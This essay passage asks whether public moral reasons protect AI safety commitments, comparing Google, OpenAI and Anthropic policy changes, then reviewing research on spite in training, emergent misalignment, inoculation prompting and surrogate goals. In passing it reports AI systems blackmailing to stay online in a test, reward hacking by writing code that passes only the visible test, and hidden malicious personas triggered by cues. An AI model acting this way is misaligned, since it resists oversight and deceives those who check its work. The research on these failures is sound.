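A company can avoid the penalty for dropping a moral reason by never giving that reason in public. If the only record of the researcher's fear is in a training log, outsiders can't call the company a hypocrite for ignoring it. In the earlier example where the product benefit fell to 2, a company that gives no weight to the advocates' purpose keeps the safeguard only if the burden of removing it rises from 0.5 to at least 2. If a scandal over a broken moral promise would add 3 to that burden, the company keeps the safeguard only if it thinks a scandal is at least 50 per cent likely. When the reason appears only in a private log, the likelihood is close to zero.

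The company's own staff are the people most likely to read a private record. *Psychological Reactance to Leader Moral Hypocrisy* reports a survey of employees and their managers, followed by laboratory experiments. When managers promoted ethics without practising it, employees felt the managers were restricting their freedom, and misbehaved more at work. An AI company that depends on a few researchers might take this risk seriously. But most employees never read training logs, so the researcher would have to tell her colleagues why the scoring rule exists.

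The audience must also believe that the company meant what it said. *A question of commitment* reports a preregistered experiment in which voters distinguished parties that seemed committed to a position from parties that were manoeuvring for advantage, whether or not the voters agreed with the policy. Voters with populist attitudes, who tend to be sceptical of all parties' motives, made less of a distinction. If the public sees an AI company's moral statements as marketing, it will not give the company much credit for making them or be very shocked when the company drops them.

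A company that people did believe can still excuse itself by saying that competitors forced its decision, as AI developers have done when dropping a pledge. In the studies by Kreps and colleagues, this kind of appeal to outside circumstances made leaders look braver, though no less hypocritical. But competition is also a practical reason for leaving a moral position, and participants judged that kind of change especially harshly. Nobody seems to have tested which reaction is stronger when a company gives this excuse. It probably depends on whether people think the competitors really left the company no choice.

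Staff turnover weakens the other form of protection, people's reluctance to give up a moral reason. A vegetarian has to persuade herself before she goes back to eating meat, but the person who removes a company's safeguard may never have met the person who believed in it. If 15 per cent of a team leaves each year, about 44 per cent of the original members remain after five years. New leaders can also change what the remaining staff believe. PsyPost's *New study indicates Republicans revised their moral beliefs* describes research in which Republicans' moral views moved closer to Donald Trump's around the 2016 election. Employees are not party supporters, but they also have reasons to agree with their leaders.

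A new chief executive can truthfully say that she never held the old moral stance. Kreps's participants judged individual leaders who had changed their own minds, so the results don't show whether people would judge a successor as harshly for abandoning it. Tavits's evidence on parties gives some reason to think that an organisation can be punished for breaking with its past.

The risk of punishment may also discourage companies from giving moral reasons. In a University of Utah article about the research, Kreps says that leaders who take a moral stance "look inspiring and persuasive at first" but end up looking worse if they change their minds. Neuroscience News' *Mind Changing Can Be Risky* quotes her advice to take moral stances only with the beliefs to back them up. A company lawyer who followed that advice would prefer to give "brand protection" as the reason in any document that might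 become public. The companies that still gave moral reasons would then be mostly those that expected to keep their word, which would make the selection problem worse.

This suggests that a moral reason makes a safeguard harder to remove only if the reason is public and believed. Public here means known to people who could make trouble for the company, including its employees. A moral reason recorded in a private log should not make removal any harder, though it may still help protect the safeguard while the people who accepted it are in charge, or if their successors read it and agree.

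The prediction would be wrong if companies were as quick to drop moral commitments that the public knew about and believed as they were to drop practical commitments of similar cost and prominence. It would also be wrong if private moral reasons made safeguards harder to remove even for managers who didn't share those reasons. Comparing only announced removals would miss commitments that were dropped quietly, because a company that fears being called hypocritical may stop keeping a promise without withdrawing it.

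## AI developers' openly motivated commitments under pressure

Since the start of 2025, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each dropped or narrowed a public commitment whose stated purpose was to prevent serious harm. Because the commitments and the reasons for them were public, each company risked being accused of hypocrisy. Anthropic has also kept two safeguards of this kind, one of them through a costly dispute with the US military. These five cases are the closest real counterparts to a scoring rule with the researcher's fear written beside it, though none was meant to prevent extreme suffering.

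### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic (2023) promised to apply stricter safeguards once its models were capable enough to need them, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's rules for handling dangerous germs. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would "pause the scaling" (stop making its models more capable) or delay their release. The stated reason was catastrophic risk, which Anthropic defined as large-scale devastation caused directly by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths.

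Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the pledge perhaps the most notable part of the policy. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. It dropped that language after two years and five months, in version 3.0 on 24 February 2026.

The main reason Anthropic gave for the change was a collective action problem. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would decide how fast AI advances, and "responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research". The announcement of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), adds that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the US federal government had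 shown little interest in safety rules, and that some of the safeguards planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build alone.

Anthropic claimed that keeping the pledge could make a catastrophe more likely, not that catastrophes had come to matter less. On that claim, S in the keep-or-remove rule, the safeguard's value for the advocates' own purpose, is negative, so the more weight a developer gives that purpose, the more reason it has to drop the safeguard. Recording the purpose helps protect a safeguard from an engineer who has never heard of that purpose, but much less from a manager who shares it and has concluded that the safeguard defeats it.

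Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic reached that conclusion because of the argument or because a pause would have been bad for business. The company concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the pledge before it had forced a pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real. But they think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, which might have pushed governments and other companies to act. They also think Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks without the pledge.

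They were less troubled than some other critics because they had never thought a pause very likely. The pledge had always had an escape clause. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the clause, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's own thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund say that many people nonetheless took the pledge as binding, that Anthropic failed to correct them, and that some have now lost trust in its commitments. The experiments on dropping a moral stance would lead one to expect this kind of reaction, though nobody has measured how much it has hurt the company.

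Anthropic's old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The people responsible for a strict promise can therefore become reluctant to look for the evidence that would activate it, even while the promise remains official policy. GovAI's analysts thought it better for Anthropic to drop the pledge openly than to keep it and invoke the escape clause.

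Part of the pledge survives in two conditional promises about models that could automate the work of top research teams. The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if all competitors at that level can make such an argument, in which case Anthropic will delay as needed to match them. Neither promise covers the case that worried people in 2023, a close race in which some competitors are careless. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, as any company is.

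In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a list of safety goals it would grade itself against. It says these goals are not "hard commitments". The reports could expose a gap between what Anthropic does and what it thinks the whole industry should do. But they can't block a model's release. Anthropic also decides what to leave out of the public version, with outside review only in some circumstances.

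### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In June 2018, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons and other technologies mainly intended to injure people, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and technologies that violated international law and human rights. It also included technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Google wrote that, as a leader in AI, it felt "a deep responsibility to get this right".

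The company had a more immediate reason to publish something, because employees objected to its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that thousands signed a petition against the work in April and dozens resigned the following month. For the employees, the pledge had an open rationale, since they wanted Google to stay out of the weapons business and it said publicly that it would. Some executives may have cared more about ending the revolt. If so, the pledge reverses the invented case of the scoring rule, because Google put the moral reason on the record but not the business reason.

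Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025, six years and eight months after adopting them. In *Responsible AI*, Google said that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that Google made the change weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Donald Trump's inauguration.

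Google announced that it was updating its principles to focus on three tenets, beginning with "Bold Innovation". Its explanation never mentions weapons or surveillance, so readers had to compare the old list with the new text to find that the commitments on both had been removed. Those were the two commitments an outsider could most easily have checked. Google still promised to stay consistent with international law and human rights, and to weigh benefits against risks, which were the two vaguest entries on the 2018 list.

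The same post announced that Google had extended another openly motivated commitment, its Frontier Safety Framework, to cover the risk that an AI system might deliberately undermine human control. The framework sets out protocols for dangerous capabilities in advanced models. Google therefore gave up one safeguard with a moral purpose and strengthened another on the same day. The obvious difference is that the military wanted to buy what the first safeguard prohibited, while no customer was asking for a model that undermines human control.

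Employees had less success the second time. In late April 2026, more than 600 of them signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse classified military work, and Google signed a contract for such work at almost the same time, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". A Google spokesperson said the company still believed that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

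The contract contains similar words, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, and Google has agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told the publication that under this language such uses would be unwelcome but wouldn't breach the contract. Google can therefore keep stating much of the old reason in public without having a safeguard based on it.

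The company also withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice control for drone swarms. According to records described in The Straits Times' *Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work*, it withdrew after an internal ethics review but officially cited a lack of "resourcing". If the review was the real cause, the official explanation omits Google's moral reason for withdrawing. A manager who later has spare engineers and reads only that explanation would see no objection to entering the next competition.

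### Persuasion in OpenAI's framework

In late 2023, OpenAI introduced its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the counterpart to Anthropic's policy. OpenAI set out to rate how much risk its models posed in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. It hoped that tracking each risk as it grew would let the company "get in front of escalating threats".

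About 16 months later, on 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), leaving three. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible to count. For persuasion, OpenAI pointed to its Model Spec, which already prohibited using its products to manipulate political views.

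This resembles the engineer's argument at the bargaining company, where a filter seemed to have replaced the scoring rule. Here the replacement is only partial. OpenAI's rating would have measured how persuasive a model was. Its rule in the Model Spec limits what the model does when a user asks for political manipulation, and it doesn't cover a model that talks people out of their savings or persuades an employee to give it access. Two months earlier, OpenAI had justified its caution about political manipulation by saying that its models were getting better at persuasion. It then used the rule as a reason to stop tracking that improvement within its main framework for severe risks.

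In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that persuasion was no longer even one of the framework's research categories, a lower tier for dangers that OpenAI was still studying. He had thought its inclusion was one of the best features of the first version because other companies' frameworks lacked it. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe gave a milder reading in Fortune (2025), suggesting that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider matter for society and regulators, or deal with it elsewhere in its existing rules. A shorter list has some merit, because a company that tracks every conceivable harm may do it badly, and it is hard to say when a persuasive chatbot becomes a severe danger in the way that a biological weapon is.

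Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee who wrote about the 2021 ban on erotica, was glad that the company had updated the framework at all. But he noticed that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given further training for a particular use), and he accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". OpenAI had published the new text, but readers had to find this change for themselves.

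### Anthropic's refusal at the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence that an openly motivated limit can survive when it becomes expensive. According to Financial Express' *AI for warfare*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, insisted during contract negotiations that the Pentagon not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, or for lethal autonomous weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human oversight. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful purposes, and Amodei replied that the company could not agree "in good conscience".

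Anthropic lost a Pentagon deal in February 2026 over two restrictions. In March the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label normally reserved for foreign adversaries, which restricted military contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued, and a judge blocked the designation while the case continued. OpenAI, xAI and later Google all signed agreements like the one Anthropic had refused. By late April, after Anthropic had released Claude Mythos, its most capable model so far, the two sides were reportedly talking again, but nobody had confirmed a deal and Anthropic had not publicly withdrawn either restriction.

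Anthropic's restrictions are much narrower than Google's 2018 pledge, which ruled out weapons altogether. Anthropic objected to only one type of weapon and one type of surveillance, and offered the military much else. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) includes Anthropic among four AI companies with close ties to the US military. A narrow limit gives up less business and is easier to defend in public, since people who support a strong military may still dislike domestic surveillance. Google's pledge might have lasted longer if it had covered only these two uses, though this is a guess.

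Anthropic held to these limits in the same month that it dropped its pledge to pause. Its leaders and owners were the same in both cases, and both commitments had a publicly known moral purpose, so that purpose can't explain why only one survived.

Part of the difference is probably that Anthropic had less to lose by refusing the Pentagon, which was one customer, albeit one that could frighten off others. A long pause could have lost Anthropic its place among the leading developers. The two reasons also differ in how much they depend on what competitors do. Anthropic said it had to give up the pledge because less careful rivals would otherwise take the lead. It could have made a similar case for signing the Pentagon's contract, since the military was going to get AI from somebody, perhaps with weaker limits. But Amodei appealed to conscience, and a company that refuses to take part in something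 it thinks wrong has the same reason to refuse after its rivals have agreed. If its aim is instead to reduce the total risk in the world, it may find that its restraint no longer achieves much once rivals go ahead.

The researcher at the bargaining company fears an outcome, so a manager could tell her that competitors will train spiteful models whatever the company does. She can answer that fewer spiteful models are still better than more. If she also believes that nobody should build a machine that wants to harm others, she could ask the company to record that reason too, since it would be harder for a competitor to undermine.

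### Costs and outcomes compared

The remaining case is ASL-3, a set of protections that Anthropic activated in May 2025. They include security measures against model theft and filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic developed the filters to comply with its policy, and says it could do so "at reasonable costs". In July 2026 it was still promising to maintain or improve the protections whatever its competitors do.

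| Commitment | Stated reason | Cost of keeping it | Pressure to drop it | Outcome | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no AI for weapons or abusive surveillance | Responsibility to prevent injury and abuse | Military business | Competition, national security, perhaps a new administration | Removed, February 2025 | 6 years 8 months |
| OpenAI: tracking persuasion | Getting ahead of growing threats | Testing, and possible limits on release | A wish for fewer, more severe categories | Removed, April 2025 | About 1 year 4 months |
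| Anthropic: pausing without adequate safeguards | Preventing catastrophe | Possibly its place among leading developers | Rivals that had made no equivalent promise | Narrowed to two conditional promises, February 2026 | 2 years 5 months |
| Anthropic: limits on military use | Conscience and democratic values | A Pentagon deal, and the supply-chain designation | Direct demand from a government | Still held in late April 2026 | Openly contested from early 2026 |
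| Anthropic: ASL-3 protections | Preventing chemical and biological attacks | Moderate, by its own account | Little that is publicly visible | Still promised in July 2026 | Since May 2025 |

The ASL-3 protections have survived a much easier test than the limits on military use. No large customer has publicly demanded that Claude help with nerve agents, and a scandal over such help would be terrible for business, so the product reason and the moral reason both favor keeping the protections. Their survival shows little about whether the moral reason alone would be enough.

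A commitment can achieve more than its duration suggests. Anthropic says its old policy pushed staff to build better filters by making safeguards a condition of launching new models. The company has since weakened the policy, but the filters remain. It also says the policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, and informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. If an openly motivated commitment leaves behind working tools or legislation, less is lost when it is later removed than the table suggests.

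### Small changes in a long policy

Companies can give up a commitment gradually, through small changes in wording that are harder to notice than a dramatic reversal. Anthropic's policy is useful for studying this because the company publishes every version and logs the differences. It revised the policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. At least five of those revisions dropped, narrowed or loosened something, and four of the five also added something.

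| Revision | Something Anthropic loosened or dropped | Something it added |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full evaluations every six months instead of every three | A threshold for models that speed up AI research |
| March 2025 | A promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| May 2025 | Protection against theft by sophisticated insiders, under ASL-3 | Nothing comparable |
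| February 2026 | The pledge to pause | Risk reports and public safety goals |
| July 2026 | Sharing fully unredacted risk reports with all regular-clearance staff | A duty to disclose that a public report has redactions |

Anthropic's reasons for the smaller changes were mostly managerial and had little to do with a debate over catastrophe. It said that evaluations every three months had left teams too little time to improve their methods, and that defining tests level by level would add unnecessary complexity. It narrowed the circulation of unredacted reports, which now go to at least 200 employees, partly because the company was growing. These reasons are sensible, and some of the changes may well have improved safety. But they also show that stating a moral purpose at the top of a document doesn't ensure that anyone will defend each clause. Anthropic removed the clause about insiders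 in the same month that it first put the ASL-3 standard into effect, arguing that a few employees capable of stealing a model didn't add much to the risks the standard was meant to address.

Counts of kept and broken promises would be more useful than a list of revisions, but the available figures are sparse and come mostly from the developer. After the policy's first year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported four kinds of shortfall. It finished one round of evaluations three days late, replaced some of its autonomy tests without formally changing the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design the tests in one domain around a required safety margin. It judged that all four posed minimal risk.

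In two of these cases, Anthropic then relaxed the requirement it had missed. It doubled the interval between evaluations, and replaced the numerical safety margin with a more general estimate because it didn't think the science could support the number. After such a change, a tally of broken promises would improve even if the company behaved exactly as before, so any measure of compliance also needs a record of how the promises have changed. Anthropic now plans to commission an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year, which would help measure compliance but not track changes to the promises.

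Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's since 2023. Together with Anthropic, they are a natural group to follow. Researchers could list every commitment in the 12 frameworks on the date it appeared, then record when each one was weakened, strengthened or missed, and what reason the company gave. The analysts also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their promises without publishing as much in return. If that happens, the 12 records won't be independent, and one company's decision could be mistaken for a general tendency of openly motivated safeguards to fail.

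### The limits of a hand-picked set

The three dropped or narrowed commitments are enough to refute the claim that an open reason prevents removal, but not to estimate how often removal happens. They were in force for about 10.4 years in total, which would give a removal rate of about 0.29 a year. But they are on the list because their developers gave them up. If seven similar commitments had each survived for three years without news coverage, the total would be 31.4 years and the rate about 0.1. These two rates are almost exactly those used for borrowed and open reasons in the earlier examples, so the choice of cases alone could produce the whole difference between them.

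The set also has the selection problem common to openly motivated safeguards. Anthropic's founders and staff may have cared more about catastrophic risk than most developers before they wrote any policy, and such a company might have resisted the Pentagon even without a published principle. The comparison with Google gives this some support, since the two companies now name nearly the same two uses of AI as unacceptable, but only Anthropic demanded a contract that would rule them out.

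Giving an open reason for a commitment does seem to make a developer explain itself when it changes the commitment, but how much it explains varies. Anthropic published a detailed account of why it had given up its pledge to pause, including parts of its original plan that had failed. OpenAI gave a short reason for dropping persuasion. Google published an explanation that didn't mention the changes it was explaining. An explanation can be useful even when it changes nothing, because outsiders can argue with it. GovAI's analysts responded to Anthropic's by pointing out that if regulation is the answer to a collective action problem, Anthropic should be pushing for it harder than it has.

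The companies may have given these explanations more because the safeguards were public than because the reasons for them were moral. All five safeguards were public, and a company that dropped a well-known promise about customer privacy, for example, would probably also have to explain itself, even if it had only ever defended the promise as good for business. OpenAI's long public account of its changing rules on refusals suggests the same. The reason for the researcher's scoring rule would be stated openly, but in a private log, and none of these cases shows what happens to a safeguard like that. Evidence would have to come from inside a company, perhaps from former employees who remember both the log entry and the decision made at the meeting.

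## Suffering-risk safeguards and the mainstream reasons offered for them

The bargaining company's scoring rule is invented, but developers could adopt real safeguards against s-risks. Most of the concrete proposals come from the Center on Long-Term Risk, whose researchers want developers to avoid rewarding spite in training, keep models from taking on malicious characters, and preserve ways for AI systems to settle disputes without carrying out their threats. A developer could accept each of these for a reason unrelated to s-risks, but some of those reasons could disappear much more easily than others.

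### Four ways training could favour spite

A spiteful AI might cause suffering simply because it wants to harm someone, and it might also start more fights. Macé and colleagues point out that a war that destroys resources on both sides seems less bad to a spiteful agent, because it welcomes its opponent's losses. They describe four ways training could select for spite.

| How spite could arise | Example | Proposed remedy |
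|---|---|---|
| It makes threats believable | In the game of Chicken, a driver swerves for an opponent who doesn't seem to mind a crash | Leave games of this type out of training |
| It improves the model's rank | The company keeps only the model that finishes first | Score each model on its own results, and replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills |
| The model copies it from people | Human demonstrators retaliate when they gain nothing by it | Instruct the demonstrators and filter their examples |
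| A useful habit spreads too far | A model that learned to deter cheats comes to value punishment itself | Search for situations that provoke conflict, and penalise spiteful behaviour in them |

Ranking models against one another is the simplest case. Suppose two models have ten points each, and one can give up one point to make the other lose three. If the company keeps whichever model finishes ahead, the attacker wins 9–7, but if it scores each model on its own total, the attacker only loses a point.

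Excessive punishment is harder to catch. Two models may learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. While both keep cooperating, neither carries out the punishment, so training never corrects its harshness. Macé and colleagues still want AI systems to sometimes punish uncooperative behaviour. Researchers don't yet have good tests for telling a sensible deterrent from spite.

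The obvious product reason for all these remedies is that customers don't want a hostile chatbot, but a cheap output filter could remove that reason, as one did for the scoring rule.

The researcher could have chosen a mainstream reason that was less likely to weaken. A business that uses an AI agent to negotiate with its suppliers loses money whenever the agent turns down a good deal to hurt the other side. The agent can do that in polite messages, so a filter wouldn't help. This reason could also fail, for example if the AI company's largest customers want an agent that wins and don't mind losing some deals.

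The remedies might also disappear in different ways. A company needs to filter human demonstrations only while it trains on them. If it switches to examples written by another AI model, it will probably drop the filter along with the old data, even though the new examples may contain just as much vengeful behavior. A company that has removed zero-sum games may be tempted to bring them back because they train competitive skills, and Macé and colleagues accept that someone has to show their remedies don't make models much less competitive. They would also keep the zero-sum games that some safety methods depend on, such as debate, in which two models argue against each other. An engineer who has read only that "competitive games made the chatbot rude" can't tell which games to leave out of training.

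The s-risk reason for reducing spite is far from certain. An AI that shares human values but lacks spite might get worse deals from ruthless rivals. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because the rivals may not know how spiteful the AI is. Still, they judge spite reduction only moderately more likely to do good than harm. A developer who knew only about rude replies wouldn't know to look for evidence on whether reducing spite could do harm.

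### Emergent misalignment and malicious personas

The Center on Long-Term Risk worries about traits such as spite, sadism and punitiveness, and now studies how such traits emerge in language models. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, from an experiment reported in 2025. Researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) to write insecure code when people asked for programming help. The model then began to praise Nazis, lie and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

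The Center on Long-Term Risk collaborated on that discovery and helped show that training on reward hacking could have the same effect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on harmless examples that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, and it also became more broadly misaligned.

The Center's explanation is that a model absorbs many personas from human writing, each a bundle of traits that tend to occur together, so training on one trait can bring out the rest. If developers fail to align a powerful AI, the Center would prefer it to be indifferent to people rather than malicious, because a sadistic AI could do much worse than destroy everything of value.

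The Center on Long-Term Risk makes this case differently for different readers. The agenda on its own website opens with suffering risks (s-risks). *A Case for Model Persona Research*, which the Center wrote for the wider AI safety community, opens with the difficulty of getting models to behave well in situations unlike their training. It then gives two reasons in one sentence: preventing malicious personas probably reduces both existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) and s-risk. An AI company that copied that sentence into a training log would have recorded both reasons.

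A company is more likely to learn of the work from a technical paper. Tan and colleagues, most of whom were at the Center, introduce their method as a way for a model to learn useful behaviour from training data without unwanted side effects. This description is accurate and gives a good enough reason to use the method. But an engineer who read only the introduction wouldn't learn why the Center cares especially about malice.

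Developers have their own reasons to avoid malicious personas. In a test scenario, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to stay online, and the company later blamed this mainly on internet text that portrays AI as evil, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). A developer that wants to sell a trustworthy assistant will try to prevent blackmail even if it has never heard of s-risks, but it may be satisfied once the bad behaviour stops appearing in tests.

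### Inoculation prompting

Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with the aim of teaching it only the capitals. They added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, then removed it after training. The model then answered in English and still often used capitals. Their explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to use Spanish in general.

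The same method works on worse traits. When Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, they almost eliminated the emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code, reward hacking and odd tastes. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that, across three smaller models, between 6.6 and 7.3 per cent of answers were misaligned without inoculation, compared with 0.2 or 0.3 per cent with a strong inoculation prompt.

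Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues developed the method independently through a fellowship programme at Anthropic and, at Tan's suggestion, used the same name for it in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). One problem they studied was reward hacking, such as when a model writes code that returns the right answer only for the test it can see. They trained a model entirely on cheating solutions like this, adding instructions that asked for code that would fail on other inputs. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems properly than it had before training.

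Wichers and colleagues had a practical reason to look for a method like inoculation. The usual remedy for reward hacking is better oversight, such as tests that a model can't cheat. Anthropic presents inoculation as an alternative because such oversight can be difficult or expensive.

That reason would weaken if better oversight became easy. Once a company has coding tasks that models can't cheat on, it has no cheating solutions to inoculate against, and the extra instruction seems unnecessary. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculating clean data did not significantly harm performance on the trained tasks, but in one case it made the model worse at following instructions. An engineer would therefore have a small reason to delete the instruction and no obvious reason to keep it. Yet the experiment with odd tastes suggests that a model can become malicious after training on data that contains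 no cheating.

A company that adopts inoculation against reward hacking may not have the protection the Center wants, even at the start. Tan and colleagues found that an inoculation prompt works only if it describes the behaviour in question. An instruction to cheat on a test may prevent the malice that comes from learning to cheat, but there is little reason to expect it to help with malice learned from music reviews. The company would need a prompt about malice for that, and would probably write one only if somebody had told it that malice was part of the problem.

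The stated purpose also affects how a company checks whether inoculation worked. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, with and without an inoculation prompt, on answers that matched Hitler's biography and were all in an unusual format. They then asked the model questions in the same format.

| | No inoculation | Inoculated, with no special prompt | Inoculated, with the training prompt restored |
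|---|---|---|---|
| Says its name is Hitler | 31% | 1% or less in seven of ten training runs | Nearly 100% |
| Gives misaligned answers | 11% | 6% | 13% |

A prompt with the opposite meaning, telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought back the Hitler persona in a substantial share of answers. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues inoculated a model against insecure code. It behaved well with no special prompt, but became misaligned when they merely told it to be "maximally truth-seeking". Inoculation had tied the bad persona to certain cues instead of removing it. They still think the method can be worth using. The problem was smaller when the model trained on its own answers, as it does in the reinforcement learning where Anthropic has used inoculation. But a team that only wants fewer hacks could stop checking once the hacking rate falls, while a team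 that fears malice has a reason to keep looking for cues that trigger the persona.

Some of the most useful criticism of inoculation has come from the Center itself. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, listed among the Center's publications in *Summer Update 2026*, its report on the first half of the year, repeats seven earlier experiments. Part of the apparent benefit came from the change of prompt alone between training and testing. In one experiment, training a model under an irrelevant prompt substantially reduced emergent misalignment. Inoculation also often suppressed the trait the developer wanted to keep.

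The Center has since proposed a replacement. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train a small add-on to show only the bad trait. They attach it to the model during the main training, so that training puts less pressure on the model to learn the trait, and then remove it. Unlike a prompt, the add-on works for traits that the model refuses to display on request, such as hate speech. In its basic form, it also left fewer and weaker hidden cues. It compared well with the alternatives across nine experiments, but the margins of error were too wide to show how much better it was.

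If a company replaces inoculation prompts with adapters, an outsider might think the company has removed an s-risk safeguard when it has actually improved it. A company could also lose the safeguard without realizing it. If it adopted inoculation prompts only to prevent cheating, it might replace them with uncheatable tests and believe that it has kept the protection.

An advocate also needs to be careful about which benefits she promises. Wichers and colleagues reported that inoculation made a model less sycophantic, or less likely to agree with users who were wrong. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* used a stricter version of their test and found that the method rarely got models to correct the user's mistake. If an advocate had recommended inoculation to a product team as a fix for sycophancy, that result would have undermined her case, even though it doesn't directly concern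 malice.

### Safe Pareto improvements

The Center on Long-Term Risk's other main proposal concerns bargaining between powerful AI systems. Suppose two systems each commit to demanding 60 per cent of some resource before learning what the other has done. If neither can back down, they may fight. The Center wants AI systems to be able to use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies. The agents don't have to agree on what a fair division would be.

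One kind of SPI is a surrogate goal. Imagine that company A's system and company B's are dividing up an electricity supply, and B's system threatens to cut off a hospital unless it gets the larger share. Usually A's system gives way, but sometimes it refuses and B's system carries out the threat.

Now suppose that before bargaining starts, company A gives its system a new goal of preventing the deletion of a worthless file, and weights this goal very slightly more than protecting the hospital. B's system then does best by threatening the file. A's system gives in as often as it would have for the hospital, so B's system gets the same deals as before. But when bargaining fails, only the file is lost. A surrogate goal like this might also redirect a future AI's threat to create enormous suffering.

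Another kind of SPI is a simulated war. The two systems bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they simulate the war and accept its result.

A surrogate goal is perhaps the clearest example of a safeguard that needs its reason written down. An engineer who found that the company's system valued a worthless file above a hospital would reasonably think this was a dangerous bug and fix it. Giving "brand protection" as the reason for the setting would not change her mind, because the setting looks bad for the brand.

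The Center isn't asking developers to install surrogate goals yet. In late 2025 it said it had begun drafting policies to propose to AI companies, and its April 2026 agenda describes a planned "pitch" to their technical staff. It plans to ask companies to avoid ruling out SPIs by accident, where this takes little effort. For example, a developer might adopt a rule that sounds sensible, forbidding its AI to change its own values without human approval. If a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for that case. Some safety teams will dislike any exception to such a rule, so here the mainstream concern about AI control is partly an obstacle to the s-risk safeguard.

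In its pitch, the Center says openly that it aims to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems. Its list of planned topics doesn't include suffering, although suffering is the reason the organisation exists. It is debatable whether this rationale is open or borrowed, because the Center does care about preventing conflict but cares most about the suffering that conflict could cause.

Leaving suffering out of the pitch matters less here than it does with brand protection, because the suffering reason and the mainstream one would usually weaken together. Both would weaken, for example, if researchers learned that advanced AI systems would adopt SPIs without any help, which the Center already thinks likely. But a company that thought of catastrophe only as deaths and property damage might see little need to prevent a conflict in which AI systems tormented simulated minds, even though the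 suffering reason would still apply. Adding a sentence about suffering to the pitch would cover that case, but it might put off readers who had accepted the rest.

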